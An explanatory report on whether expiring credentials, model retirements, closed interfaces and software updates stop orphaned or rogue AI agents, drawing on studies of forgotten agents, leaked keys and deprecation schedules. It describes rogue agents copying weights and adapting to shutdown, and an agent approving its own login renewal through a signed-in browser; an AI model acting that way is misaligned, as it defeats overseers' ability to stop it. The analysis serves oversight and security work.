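# Do expiring credentials, retired interfaces and software updates limit how long unsupervised AI agents survive?

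## What an unsupervised agent depends on, and how each dependency ends

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to decide what to do next, and then does it. The model is usually a large language model, which by itself only produces text. A surrounding program sends the model a goal and a list of tools (search the web, run a command, send an email), runs whichever tool the model's reply names, sends back the result and repeats the process. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, add a memory, which stores records of earlier work that the agent can consult later.

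Willison's loop has a stopping condition, so many agents finish their task and halt within minutes. Others are designed to persist beyond a single task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that run continuously, those that start on a schedule, and those that start on demand but keep their records between sessions.

An unsupervised agent acts without anyone currently watching or directing it. It may be orphaned, meaning its owner has left, forgotten it or stopped attending to it, and nobody intends any harm. Or it may be rogue, meaning it keeps running against the wishes of those responsible for it. *Orphaned Agent*, an entry in NHIMG's industry glossary, emphasizes accountability, since the software may work correctly while nobody is clearly responsible for reviewing or cancelling its access.

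Lapsing credentials and changing platforms may affect orphaned and rogue agents differently. Nobody is trying to stop an orphaned agent, so nobody cancels its access, and a company may go on paying its bills. But the agent probably makes no effort to survive. It renews only what it was programmed to renew, and fails at the first step that needs a person. A rogue agent faces people who will cut off its access once they find it, and it may look for substitutes. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, describes possible future systems that acquire computing power, copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts. The boundary between the two kinds of agent is somewhat blurred, since an orphaned agent with a broad goal and many tools might look for a working password to complete its task.

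### Six dependencies

An owner normally supplies most of what an agent needs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a piece of design fiction about agents whose owners die or disappear, says the owner funds the wallet, provides the computing power, sets the objective and answers for the consequences. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reached an overlapping list by asking what an agent would need to copy itself without help. Its tests cover obtaining model weights, getting onto new computers and acquiring money or computing power, among other abilities. An agent needs less to keep running than to copy itself, but it still needs six things.

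An unsupervised agent needs access to a model. Most agents rent access from a company that runs the model and charges for each request sent over the internet. Access ends when the company switches the model off, typically after months or years, or immediately if the company closes the account. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own machine does not have this problem. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and *The Closing Window* argues that if a released model is small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster of machines, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible.

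The program also needs a machine to run on. A temporary cloud workspace may close after minutes or hours. A rented server runs until someone deletes it or the bill goes unpaid. A computer in an office cupboard runs until the power or the hardware fails, which can take years.

Credentials for outside services vary the most in how long they last. A credential is any secret or token that proves a right of access. Software usually uses an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request and that gives access to anyone who has it. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, temporary credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, while long-term access keys do not expire.

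Money runs out less predictably. A prepaid balance shrinks as the agent spends it, a payment card expires after a few years, and a company account with automatic payment may never run out of money. Customers can also cap spending. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends monthly limits but warns that spending alerts alone do not stop requests; the customer has to switch on hard enforcement. Even an enforced monthly limit presumably only pauses an agent until the next month.

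An agent also depends on the interfaces it calls. Providers change these on their own timetable, usually over months or years, and an agent with valid credentials can still break when a service stops accepting requests in the old form. Some old forms last a long time. Requests to Anthropic's Claude models include a date that specifies the interface version. A sample request in Anthropic's *Authentication* guide for the Claude API uses a version from October 2026, while one in its *Workload Identity Federation* guide uses a version from June 2023. The second guide covers a feature that reached general release only in June 2026, which suggests that the older version still works.

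The sixth dependency is the surrounding software: the program that runs the loop, its code libraries and the operating system. Unmaintained software becomes incompatible with the services around it as they change. Some software also updates itself without its owner's involvement. According to the US Department of Energy's *Claude Code* (2026), a setup card for Anthropic's coding agent, the recommended installer "auto-updates in the background". Such an update may keep an abandoned agent compatible with a changed service, or it may break a script that relied on the old version.

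### Expiry, rotation, revocation and retirement

An expiring credential stops working on a date that the issuer or user set when creating it. If a Claude API key has a 30-day expiration, every request that uses it after 30 days returns an error, and nobody can extend the date or reactivate the key. But Anthropic's expiration options range from three hours to "Never". OpenAI also makes expiry optional, as does Mistral, according to its *API key expiration policy*, unless the customer has a policy that sets a maximum. Many API keys therefore have no expiry date, and Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that forgotten agents in companies do keep their access.

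Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and switching the old one off. OpenAI tells users to create a replacement key, update the applications that use it, check that it works, then revoke the old key. Either a person or a program has to carry out these steps. Doppler's *OpenAI* guide describes one such program, which issues new OpenAI credentials at a set frequency. An orphaned agent keeps running after a rotation if it reads its key from the store that the rotation program updates, because it picks up the new key. If someone pasted the key into a script, the agent stops when the old key is revoked.

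Revocation means that someone decides to cancel a credential before its expiry date, for instance by deleting a leaked key. It is the main way to end keys that have no expiry date, such as AWS's long-term keys, which AWS describes as valid "until you manually revoke them". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the revocation of fixed API keys as "manual, irregular". The paper also identifies a practical obstacle, the "shadow agent" that nobody registered with the organisation. The service that the agent uses may receive only a generic key, with no way to tell which agent or person is behind it.

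Some providers tie revocation to staff records. A personal Claude key stops working when its owner loses access to the organisation's account, whereas an older type, the workspace key, keeps working after its creator leaves. The personal key is better for stopping unsupervised agents, but it does not stop an agent whose owner stays but forgets about it. Cancelling one credential may also leave the agent's identity in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation from "de-provisioning", the complete removal of an agent's identity and entitlements, because an agent that has only been revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships.

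A provider retires a model or an interface by permanently switching it off, usually after notice. An agent whose program requests one particular model version starts to get errors on the day the provider retires that version, even if the agent's credentials are still valid. Something that a provider advises against using can keep working until it is retired. Anthropic, for example, calls its workspace keys "legacy" and advises customers to move off them, but the keys still work.

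### Renewal conditions

How long a right lasts and its renewal condition both matter for an unsupervised agent. The renewal condition is what someone or something must show or do to keep the right.

Some access rights can be renewed by whoever holds the old one. For example, a program can often exchange a stored login for a new one, repeatedly. Other rights, such as a server rental, renew on payment. Others require proof of control over a domain (a web address) or a particular machine, which software can usually supply. A few renew only with a person present. The coding agent Claude Code can work in background sessions while its user is away, but Anthropic warns in the product's *Authentication* guide that once the login expires, such a session stops making progress and cannot recover until the user signs in again.

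Lifetime and renewal condition vary independently, as these credentials show:

| Credential | How long it lasts | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| AWS long-term access key | No expiry | Nothing, until someone revokes it |
| AWS temporary credentials | Minutes to several hours | A new request from a holder who still has permission |
| Claude API key (Anthropic) | Three hours to no expiry | A new key, which someone creates in the web console |
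| Claude federated token (Anthropic) | One minute to 24 hours, by default one hour | Fresh proof of the machine's identity, which the program supplies |
| Claude Code long-lived token (Anthropic) | One year | A person's approval in a browser, and a paid plan |

To illustrate the last two rows, suppose an owner sets up two agents on 1 January and never looks at them again. The first uses the one-year token, which the owner got by running a command, approving access in a browser and copying the resulting string to the agent's machine. The token stops working on the following 1 January, and the agent's program has no routine for getting another.

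The second agent uses workload identity federation, in which a machine proves its identity and receives a short-lived token. The cloud platform gives the machine a signed statement of its identity. The agent's program sends this statement to Anthropic, which checks it against rules the customer wrote and returns a token that lasts one hour by default. Two minutes before the token expires, the program repeats the exchange, which adds up to about 9,000 renewals a year without anyone's involvement. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* guide describes much the same arrangement, in which the program also renews its token by repeating the exchange. On the following 1 January the second agent is still running, provided that the machine is on, the bills are paid and nobody has removed the rules.

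So the shorter-lived credential may limit the agent less. Its short life does help overseers stop a rogue agent they have noticed, because the current token stops working within about an hour after an administrator withdraws the machine's permission. A thief who copied the token also gains little. But the short life changes very little for an orphaned agent, because nobody is trying to stop it.

If a customer moves to hourly tokens but leaves an old API key in the machine's settings, Anthropic's software uses the key first and gives no warning, so the tokens' expiry may not stop the agent. When only a person is said to be able to renew a credential, that often means a person ordinarily does it. Kim and colleagues describe agents that operate graphical interfaces, and an agent with access to a browser where its owner is still signed in might be able to click the approval button itself.

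### The proposition

The idea that an unsupervised agent will stop by itself comes down to three premises:

1. The agent depends on things that lapse.
2. Those things lapse soon.
3. The agent cannot renew or replace them.

All three premises have to be true of the same dependency. Suppose an agent has a key that expires every hour but renews automatically, and runs on a server that the agent could never replace but that will last ten years. Each premise is true of something the agent relies on, yet the agent keeps running. A single dependency that meets all three is enough to stop the agent, as long as the agent cannot work without it. The agent's lifespan, meaning the time from the last human attention until it can no longer act, therefore ends when the first essential dependency fails permanently.

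What counts as "soon" also depends on the harm. A year may be tolerable for a forgotten agent that wastes a little money each month, but a week is far too long for one that is breaking into other people's computers.

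## Forgotten agents: one that stopped and many that kept their access

In early 2026 a blogger left an AI agent running on an office laptop for 23 days without giving it any instructions. The agent used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent running in the background and wakes it on a timer. At each wake-up, called a heartbeat, the agent works through a checklist of recurring tasks. The owner paid for a subscription to the agent's model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the agent stopped when the subscription lapsed.

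### Twenty-three days in a container

The owner describes the experiment in *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, a post on their blog. The program ran in a Docker container, a closed-off environment that holds a program with everything it needs. The owner monitored the agent closely for the first two weeks, then stopped intervening and only glanced at the summaries it posted to Discord, a chat service.

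The agent had completed 119 wake-ups by then and went on to reach 842. It wrote an operating manual for itself, kept a list of goals that grew to 3,488 lines, and posted on 4claw, a message board for AI agents. Nothing failed that needed a person to fix it, but the agent did get stuck once. Between wake-ups 670 and 694, the interval shrank from ten minutes to one or two, and the agent posted near-identical replies to the same three discussions until it wrote a note identifying the loop and stopped. Its own rules required it to ask for human help after ten wake-ups without progress, but any reply counted as progress, so it never asked. A loop like that could considerably shorten the time an agent with a prepaid balance keeps running.

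The subscription ended around 5 March. The agent's last status entry, from early that morning, read "PROGRESS CONTINUOUS". After that, every request to the model failed. Some returned error 402 ("payment required") with a message that the service could not verify the membership, and others returned error 403 (a refusal) with a message about a usage limit. The timer kept firing every ten minutes, so the program probably made close to 300 failed requests over the next two days, while the container held about a gigabyte of memory and 25 running processes. On 7 March the owner checked the container, found the errors and shut it down.

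The 23 days include those last two, so the agent worked alone for about three weeks. The owner points out that renewing the subscription and restarting the container would bring the agent back with its files and goals intact. If the owner had left the container running, payment alone would presumably have been enough for the agent to resume at its next wake-up. If the subscription had renewed automatically, the agent would not have stopped, so the three weeks depend mostly on how the owner paid.

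The case also shows why losing a model differs from losing other dependencies, since an agent needs its model to work out how to replace anything else it loses, such as an email account. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that companies other than Moonshot can host, so an agent with money might have arranged a substitute before 5 March. After that date, only the surrounding program was left, and it could not have switched to a second supplier unless someone had configured one in advance. The agent had written that it aimed for economic independence, and it discussed paid work for agents on 4claw, but by the owner's account nothing it did had consequences outside the container.

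This is one agent, and the only account comes from the person who ran it. The owner still read the summaries, kept the laptop switched on and could have stepped in at any time, so the agent was not truly orphaned. A ten-minute timer would produce about 3,000 wake-ups in three weeks, but the agent recorded only 723 after the owner stepped back, and the owner does not explain the difference. Some wake-ups may have run long and delayed the next, or the count may be incomplete.

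### Agents that needed help, and an update that repaired them

Other OpenClaw agents depended on people much more. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six of them on rented cloud machines for *Agents of Chaos*, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing the agents for security failures. The paper's account of the set-up describes several points at which an agent on its own would have got stuck, although the researchers were not studying how long the agents would last.

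The researchers encouraged the agents to open their own accounts with ProtonMail, an email provider, which "required significant human assistance". An agent without an email address would find it harder to replace other services it depends on, because many require one to confirm a new account. One agent also cut off its own access to its email. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email set-up, with the researcher's approval. An orphaned agent would have had nobody to restore its account.

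The agents rarely used OpenClaw's features for working independently. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Getting one agent to check email and reply when appropriate took several days, because it kept answering messages it had already answered.

The agent in the container used the same framework and model as four of these, so it is a little surprising that it kept itself busy for three weeks. The most likely explanation is that its work was easier. An agent can write notes and post on a message board indefinitely without anyone's approval, and nobody complains if the results are poor. Both cases date from early 2026, and newer models may need much less help.

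The scheduled jobs in *Agents of Chaos* are the clearest example of an update prolonging an agent's activity. OpenClaw lets an agent schedule tasks for particular times, such as a briefing every morning. Early in the study these tasks frequently failed to run, and a person had to notice and either restart the job or message the agent to tell it to check its email. An upgrade to OpenClaw on 10 February fixed the errors, and the agents could then do scheduled work without a person restarting it.

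An orphaned agent would benefit from such a repair only if its software updated itself, as the recommended installation of Claude Code does. An OpenClaw agent that stayed on the version from before 10 February would have kept missing its scheduled tasks. It is unclear whether automatic updates would repair more agents than they break over several years.

### How quickly agents fall silent

Much larger samples are available from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted a wave of OpenClaw users in early 2026. A person has to verify each new agent by email and with a post on X. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it.

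Most of these agents went quiet almost at once. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured the time between the first and last actions of 15,082 accounts and found a median of 2.48 minutes. Only 13.1% lasted 72 hours, though that figure is probably too low because accounts that joined near the end of the study could not be observed for that long. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period of 40 days and excluded agents with fewer than five actions. Of the remaining 53,809 agents, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined 181,946 accounts and found that most had posted a few times and stopped.

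None of these measurements identifies why an account went silent, so they do not show that lapsed credentials stopped the agents. Two days without a post is also weak evidence that an agent stopped at all, since it may have kept working elsewhere after its owner removed Moltbook from its checklist. For accounts that lasted a few minutes, the most plausible explanation is that the owner tried the site and lost interest. An owner who switches an agent off is also supervising it, at least for that moment. The Moltbook data therefore suggest that most hobby agents do not last long, but they provide little information about the minority that keep running after their owners stop paying attention.

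### Idle agents inside companies

Company agents fall idle too, and they often keep their access. Arrakis Security, which sells security products for AI agents, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec reported that about 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% in 180 days. The figures come from the company's own press release, which Hackread carried as *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026).

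Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, which can make a healthy agent look abandoned if it runs rarely. Weekly and monthly agents run often enough to avoid this problem. But an agent that prepares a quarterly report waits about 91 days between runs, so it will have been idle for more than 60 days about a third of the time, even if its owner relies on it. The 180-day figure is more reliable because it could misclassify only agents that have yearly tasks or wait for rare events, such as security incidents. The share of agents that nobody uses is therefore probably closer to 44% than to 76%, at least among Arrakis's customers.

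Many agents in the Arrakis sample are idle but could start again, unlike the agent in the container, which kept trying to work after it had lost its model. About a quarter of the idle ones had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a request, without checking who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could run the agent from outside the company. Other idle agents may have broken, for instance because a provider retired the model they call. A record of the last run doesn't show whether an agent is broken or just no longer needed.

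Arrakis also found that 19% of all the agents it examined had non-expiring API keys or tokens written directly into their settings. The share of agents with open-ended access is probably higher, because an agent can also keep a permanent key in a separate password store or hold a token that its program renews automatically. However, an agent may hold a key that no longer works.

Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, told Pogorelec, "Nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it." As the head of a security company, he has an interest in saying so. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports much the same among customers of a second security company, Nudge Security. The median customer that had any agents had seven of them. Many of these agents worked through the account of the employee who built them, using permissions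 the employee had granted by clicking "allow". These permissions last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. As with Anthropic's personal keys, the access may end when the employee leaves, but it may not change if the employee only moves to another job in the same company.

Nudge also sells a remedy, so its agreement with Arrakis is weaker evidence than it seems. *GHAgentCI* (2026) provides a more independent measurement for one kind of agent. It tracked code repositories (shared folders for software projects) that had set up coding agents to run automatically, for example whenever someone proposes a change. It estimated that 10% of the repositories dropped these set-ups within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year, leaving 56% that still had one.

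These are removals from the project's files, which people generally have to make or approve. In one case, 33 repositories connected to Pulumi, a software company, removed their configurations together. An agent whose key had expired would still count as present if nobody had deleted its configuration. The data therefore support a limited version of Arrakis's claim, that people often leave an agent's configuration in place for a year or more. They don't show how many of those agents anyone is using.

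### How long leaked keys keep working

It is easier to test whether old keys still work, because anyone who finds one can send a harmless request and see whether the service accepts it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed passwords and keys, tests ones that programmers have accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub. In January 2026 it retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and just over 64% still worked.

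GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) also gives the share still valid for later years. The table below adds two estimates. The average age assumes the leaks were spread evenly over each year, and the last column compares each group with the group one year younger.

| Year of detection | Average age in January 2026 | Still valid | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 months | 77% | 23% in the first six months |
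| 2024 | 1.5 years | 70% | 9% over the next year |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 66% | 6% over the next year |
| 2022 | 3.5 years | 64% | 3% over the next year |

Most of the revocation appears to happen early. Losing 23% of secrets in six months is equivalent to losing about 41% a year, while the average loss over the following three years is about 6% a year. If secrets had stopped working at a constant rate, having 64% still working after three and a half years would mean a loss of 12% a year, and about 94% of the 2025 group should still have worked after six months, rather than 77%.

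The comparison is imperfect because the table covers four different groups of secrets. Programmers leaked different kinds of keys in 2025 than in 2022, and some providers may have become quicker at cancelling them. GitGuardian's earlier test of the 2022 group provides a partial check. Nearly 70% of that group still worked in January 2025, so it lost about 8% over the following year, compared with the 3% in the table. The later losses are therefore probably somewhat larger than the table implies. Even so, the group's losses slowed, from an average of about 13% a year before January 2025 to about 8% in the year after.

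The slowdown most likely occurs because the secrets have two kinds of owner. Some notice the leak and act within weeks, or have keys that expire soon anyway. Others never act, so their keys make up a growing share of those that still work. An orphaned agent's key would be in the second group. If the loss stayed between 6% and 8% a year, half of the keys that survived the first few months would still work eight to eleven years later, but this is a rough estimate because it extrapolates well beyond four years of data.

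Leaked keys may differ from the keys agents use in how long they last. A leak gives the owner a reason to revoke a key, and some cloud companies automatically disable keys they find in public. A forgotten agent's unleaked key gets no such attention and might last longer. However, people who publish their keys by accident may be more careless than average, and many leaked keys may belong to abandoned hobby projects, so leaked keys could instead be the ones that last longer.

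University researchers have since made a similar measurement on web pages instead of code. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including AWS, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. They had been publicly visible for 12 months on average, and some for five years, which was as far back as the researchers looked.

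They then emailed the affected organisations and tested the keys again. The number that still worked fell from 1,175 on the day of the first emails to 865 after two weeks. After 172 days, 660 keys, more than half, still worked, although the emails did not reach every organisation. The number fell by about 2% a day in the first two weeks and less than 0.2% a day afterwards, the same early drop and slow decline as in GitGuardian's data.

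Revocation rates varied widely by service. Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys, but only one key each for the messaging service Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. The study supports GitGuardian's main finding and comes from a source with no product to sell. It does not test Arrakis's finding, because Demir and colleagues did not check whether the programs using the keys were idle.

### Why owners leave old keys in place

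GitGuardian's explanation is that companies cannot replace keys "without risking production outages", meaning failures in the systems their customers use. Over the years, a key often ends up in several places, such as a website, a nightly backup job and a script written by a former employee, and nobody has a complete list. An administrator who revokes the key gets the blame when whatever still depends on it stops working, while leaving it alone most likely causes no trouble that day. Expired web certificates cause similar outages, even though nobody decided to revoke them.

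The academic results are consistent with this but do not prove it. Demir and colleagues found that owners were about twice as likely to take a key off their web page as to revoke it. Within two weeks, the number of visible keys had fallen by 50% and the number of working keys by 26%. Deleting a key from a page is safe for the owner, but anyone who has already copied the key can go on using it. The researchers suggest that some owners used the same key for several purposes and found it too burdensome to revoke, that some thought removal was enough, and that some keys were no longer in use or were harmless.

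Keys also stay exposed through ignorance and neglect. Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the warnings, 39 had not known that their keys were exposed. Others had known, including one who wrote that the problem "regrettably remained unaddressed".

Once a company decides to act, the work usually takes days. A survey of 2,800 security staff and executives by Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found that revoking or replacing a compromised credential took an average of 2.5 days (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*). When the credential belonged to software rather than a person, about 60% of the organisations still did at least part of the work by hand. These figures are the respondents' own estimates and cover only credentials that a company already knows to be compromised.

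A forgotten agent seldom reaches that point. Its credential has not leaked, so nothing triggers an alarm. In the same survey, 53% of organisations log agents' actions under a developer's name, so an administrator who reviews the logs may see only what looks like a colleague using the key every day.

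## Retired models and the closing of Twitter's free interface

A forgotten agent's key may work for years, but the model the agent uses is usually retired sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announce when they will switch off old models.

### How a company retires a model

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company usually marks a model as deprecated before retiring it. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After that date, every request that names the model returns a 404 ("not found") error. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and switched the model off on 30 November.

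Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises six months' notice for most models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks, and OpenAI can retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. Google gave 103 days' notice for its Gemini 2.0 models and 11 days for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic and OpenAI email customers who are still using a deprecated model. The email gives a company a reason to look for agents running on that model, which a permanent key never does. If the agent is orphaned, the email may go to someone who has left the company or no longer reads the account's messages. But an administrator who does read it can find the agent by downloading Anthropic's record of usage by key and model.

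### How long models last

The table below gives the lifetimes of ten well-known models.

| Model | Release | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version (OpenAI) | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 months |
| Claude 1.0 (Anthropic) | March 2023 | November 2024 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o, first version (OpenAI) | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
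| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

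Most of the release dates come from the models' full names and can be a few days earlier than the public release. The exceptions are Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose date comes from Google's *Gemini deprecations*, and Claude 1.0, whose date comes from endoflife.date, which tracks when software loses support.

The median of these ten lifetimes is 18 months. *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also estimates a median of about 1.5 years for OpenAI and Anthropic models. The exact match is partly luck, since a different choice of ten models could easily move the median by a few months.

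The post adds that the companies have recently been retiring models much faster. Anthropic's record supports this. The six Claude versions dated 2024 lasted between 12 and 25 months, while the five dated between February and September 2025 lasted between 12 and 14 months. Anthropic has retired every Claude model from before October 2025, so these figures don't leave out any longer-lived models that are still running. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's models are becoming shorter-lived, because several from 2025 are still available.

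How long an orphaned agent can last depends on how much of its model's life remains when the owner stops paying attention. If that happens at a random point in an 18-month life, the agent has nine months left on average. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because people tend to build agents on new models. Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, apparently one year after release. It will keep Claude Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027, so an agent abandoned with that model in early December 2026 would have at least 11 months left.

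### Old names that still work

Google increasingly redirects requests for an old model instead of rejecting them. Since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists a similar redirect for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 December. Gemini 4 Argon will follow on 15 December, nine weeks after its release. An orphaned agent that requests one of these models may keep running on a newer model that its owner did not choose.

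The redirection does not always keep the agent running. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replacement has different rules for function calling, the mechanism by which a model asks the surrounding program to run a tool, and it no longer accepts some older settings. A program that only asks for summaries might therefore keep working, while an agent fails the first time it uses a tool. Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, typically returns a 404 error for a retired model instead of redirecting the request.

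Redirection can also shorten an agent's life by raising its costs. Google bills redirected requests at the new model's rates, and warns that Gemini 4 Carbon, the replacement for Argon, may generate more text per request while it reasons. Carbon's price also doubled when an introductory offer ended on 30 November, so a prepaid balance would last half as long at the same rate of use.

Providers design some model names to be redirected to newer models. Google pointed "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An agent that used this name would have changed models twice without anyone editing its settings. OpenAI's names of this kind have been less durable. The company retired "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026 and "gpt-5.1-chat-latest" in July, presumably because each name covered only one family of models.

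Routing services, which pass an agent's requests on to model companies, can also redirect requests for discontinued models to newer ones. One such service does this and may change the customer's billing without notice, according to NekroAgent's *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections*.

### Replacing a model that has gone

In the simplest case, someone can make the repair by changing one line to replace the old model's name with a new one. Make, an automation platform, told its users to do this in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* for any workflow that used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4, because the workflow would otherwise fail each time it ran.

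Other settings may have to change along with the model name. Anthropic recommends replacing Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.8, which rejects any request that sets the "temperature" (how random the model's replies are) to anything but the default. A script that does so would get a different error after its model name was updated, and someone would have to delete the temperature setting too.

Like the agent in the container, an agent that has lost its only model can't make even a one-line repair. It could make the change before the shutdown, though, if it had permission to edit its own settings. OpenAI lets programs look up a model's shutdown date and tells customers that its coding agent, Codex, can move a project to a newer model. So current agents are probably capable of the edit. An orphaned agent with a narrow task might still never check the date, because its instructions don't mention it.

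Alternatively, the owner can give the program a list of fallback models to try in order. The program can move down the list without a working model. ModelsLab, which sells access to models, points out that adding a second provider takes little code when both providers accept requests in the same format. The owner still needs an account with the second provider and a way to pay for it.

Fallback models go out of date too. In June 2026 a Google customer's document-processing system lost its main model, according to *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum. The program tried two Gemini 2.0 models, but Google had retired both on 1 June, more than two weeks earlier. The next model on the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned only part of an answer. The program had not needed the first two fallbacks, so nobody had noticed they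 were gone.

Using models from several companies helps less if the owner picks them all at the same time, because they may be retired close together. For example, an owner might have chosen GPT-5 for an agent in October 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as fallbacks. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, Google began redirecting Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to a substitute the next day, and OpenAI will switch off GPT-5 on 11 December. After that, the agent would keep running only if it could work with Google's substitute.

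### The end of the Assistants API

Replacing a model's name does not help when a provider closes the whole interface. OpenAI's Assistants API stored much of an agent on OpenAI's servers, including its instructions, choice of model, list of tools and past conversations. OpenAI gave developers a year to move to a newer interface (*Assistants API beta deprecation*, 2025) and closed the old one on schedule on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*.

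The next day, in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a customer described losing a help bot. A former employee had built it by hand years earlier. The customer's key still worked for other services and the bot's reference documents were intact, but requests for its instructions returned 404 errors, and nobody had kept a copy. Another customer wrote about the closure, "I didn't know we were using it". That customer's users began complaining within hours, and the customer recovered the instructions from old logs.

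These are close to real cases of orphaned agents stopping because a dependency ended. Both became known because somebody noticed the agent was gone, so they provide little evidence about agents that stopped unnoticed. They also show that a year's notice does not help much if the person who receives it does not know the agent exists.

To make the repair, the owner has to recreate the instructions, convert the saved conversations and write code to run the tools, which the Assistants API used to run itself. This is much more work than a one-line change. OpenAI's guide recommends storing the instructions in a "reusable prompt", but the company had already scheduled reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. Anyone who moved their instructions there in August therefore had about three months before having to move them again.

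A capable agent could probably do most of this work before the closure. Afterwards it would face the same problem as the first customer, because its instructions would no longer exist anywhere it could read them. It might also get bad advice, as that customer did when OpenAI's documentation chatbot suggested two recovery methods that no longer worked.

### Twitter ends free access

Twitter, now called X, is an older and much larger example. Its API lets outside programs read and publish posts, and for years developers could use it for free. On 1 February 2023, about three months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access in a week.

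The next day, in a post that Social Media Today (2023) reproduced, Musk said he was ending free API access because scammers were abusing it. With no cost or verification, he wrote, it was "easy to spin up 100k bots to do bad things". He expected a charge of about $100 a month and checks on developers' identities to greatly reduce the problem. After complaints, Fortune (2023) reported, he promised a free version that would let bots with "good content" publish posts but not read them.

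Twitter began cutting off free access to its API almost two months after its own deadline. Engadget's *Twitter shut off its free API* (2023) dates the start to about 4 April and describes the cut-off as largely unannounced. Some developers who wanted to pay also lost access. Echobox, which publishers use to share articles, had asked for the most expensive plan and was still waiting for a reply when it lost access.

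The new plans cost $100, $5,000 and $42,000 a month, according to Research Professional News. Nieman Lab reported that the $100 plan allowed a researcher to read only 10,000 posts a month and that the top price was $210,000. By 2026 the cheapest plan cost $200, and in April of that year X replaced it with charges for each use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Customers now buy credits in advance, so an unattended bot on X stops when its credits run out, unless its owner has set up automatic payments.

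Many of the bots that journalists listed as threatened in February 2023 were useful or harmless. *RIP Twitter bots* (Mendoza, 2023) listed a bot that reported every earthquake above magnitude 5. The developer Andrei Taraschuk ran about 500 accounts that posted works of art and had nearly seven million followers combined, according to Hyperallergic's *Is This the End of Twitter's Beloved "Art Bots"?*. These lists were predictions, and some of the bots may have survived on the new plans.

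The clearest loss was Cheap Bots Done Quick, a free site where people without programming skills could make Twitter bots. iMore's *Twitter's free API is gone and apps are breaking as a result* (2023) reported that the site closed in April after eight years and 58,440 bots. Many of the bots' makers had probably stopped paying attention to them long before, although no one has counted how many were still posting. Taraschuk suspected that Twitter partly wanted to remove long-unmaintained "zombie applications". If so, some orphaned bots had kept running for years without payment or attention from their owners, and stopped once Twitter required payment.

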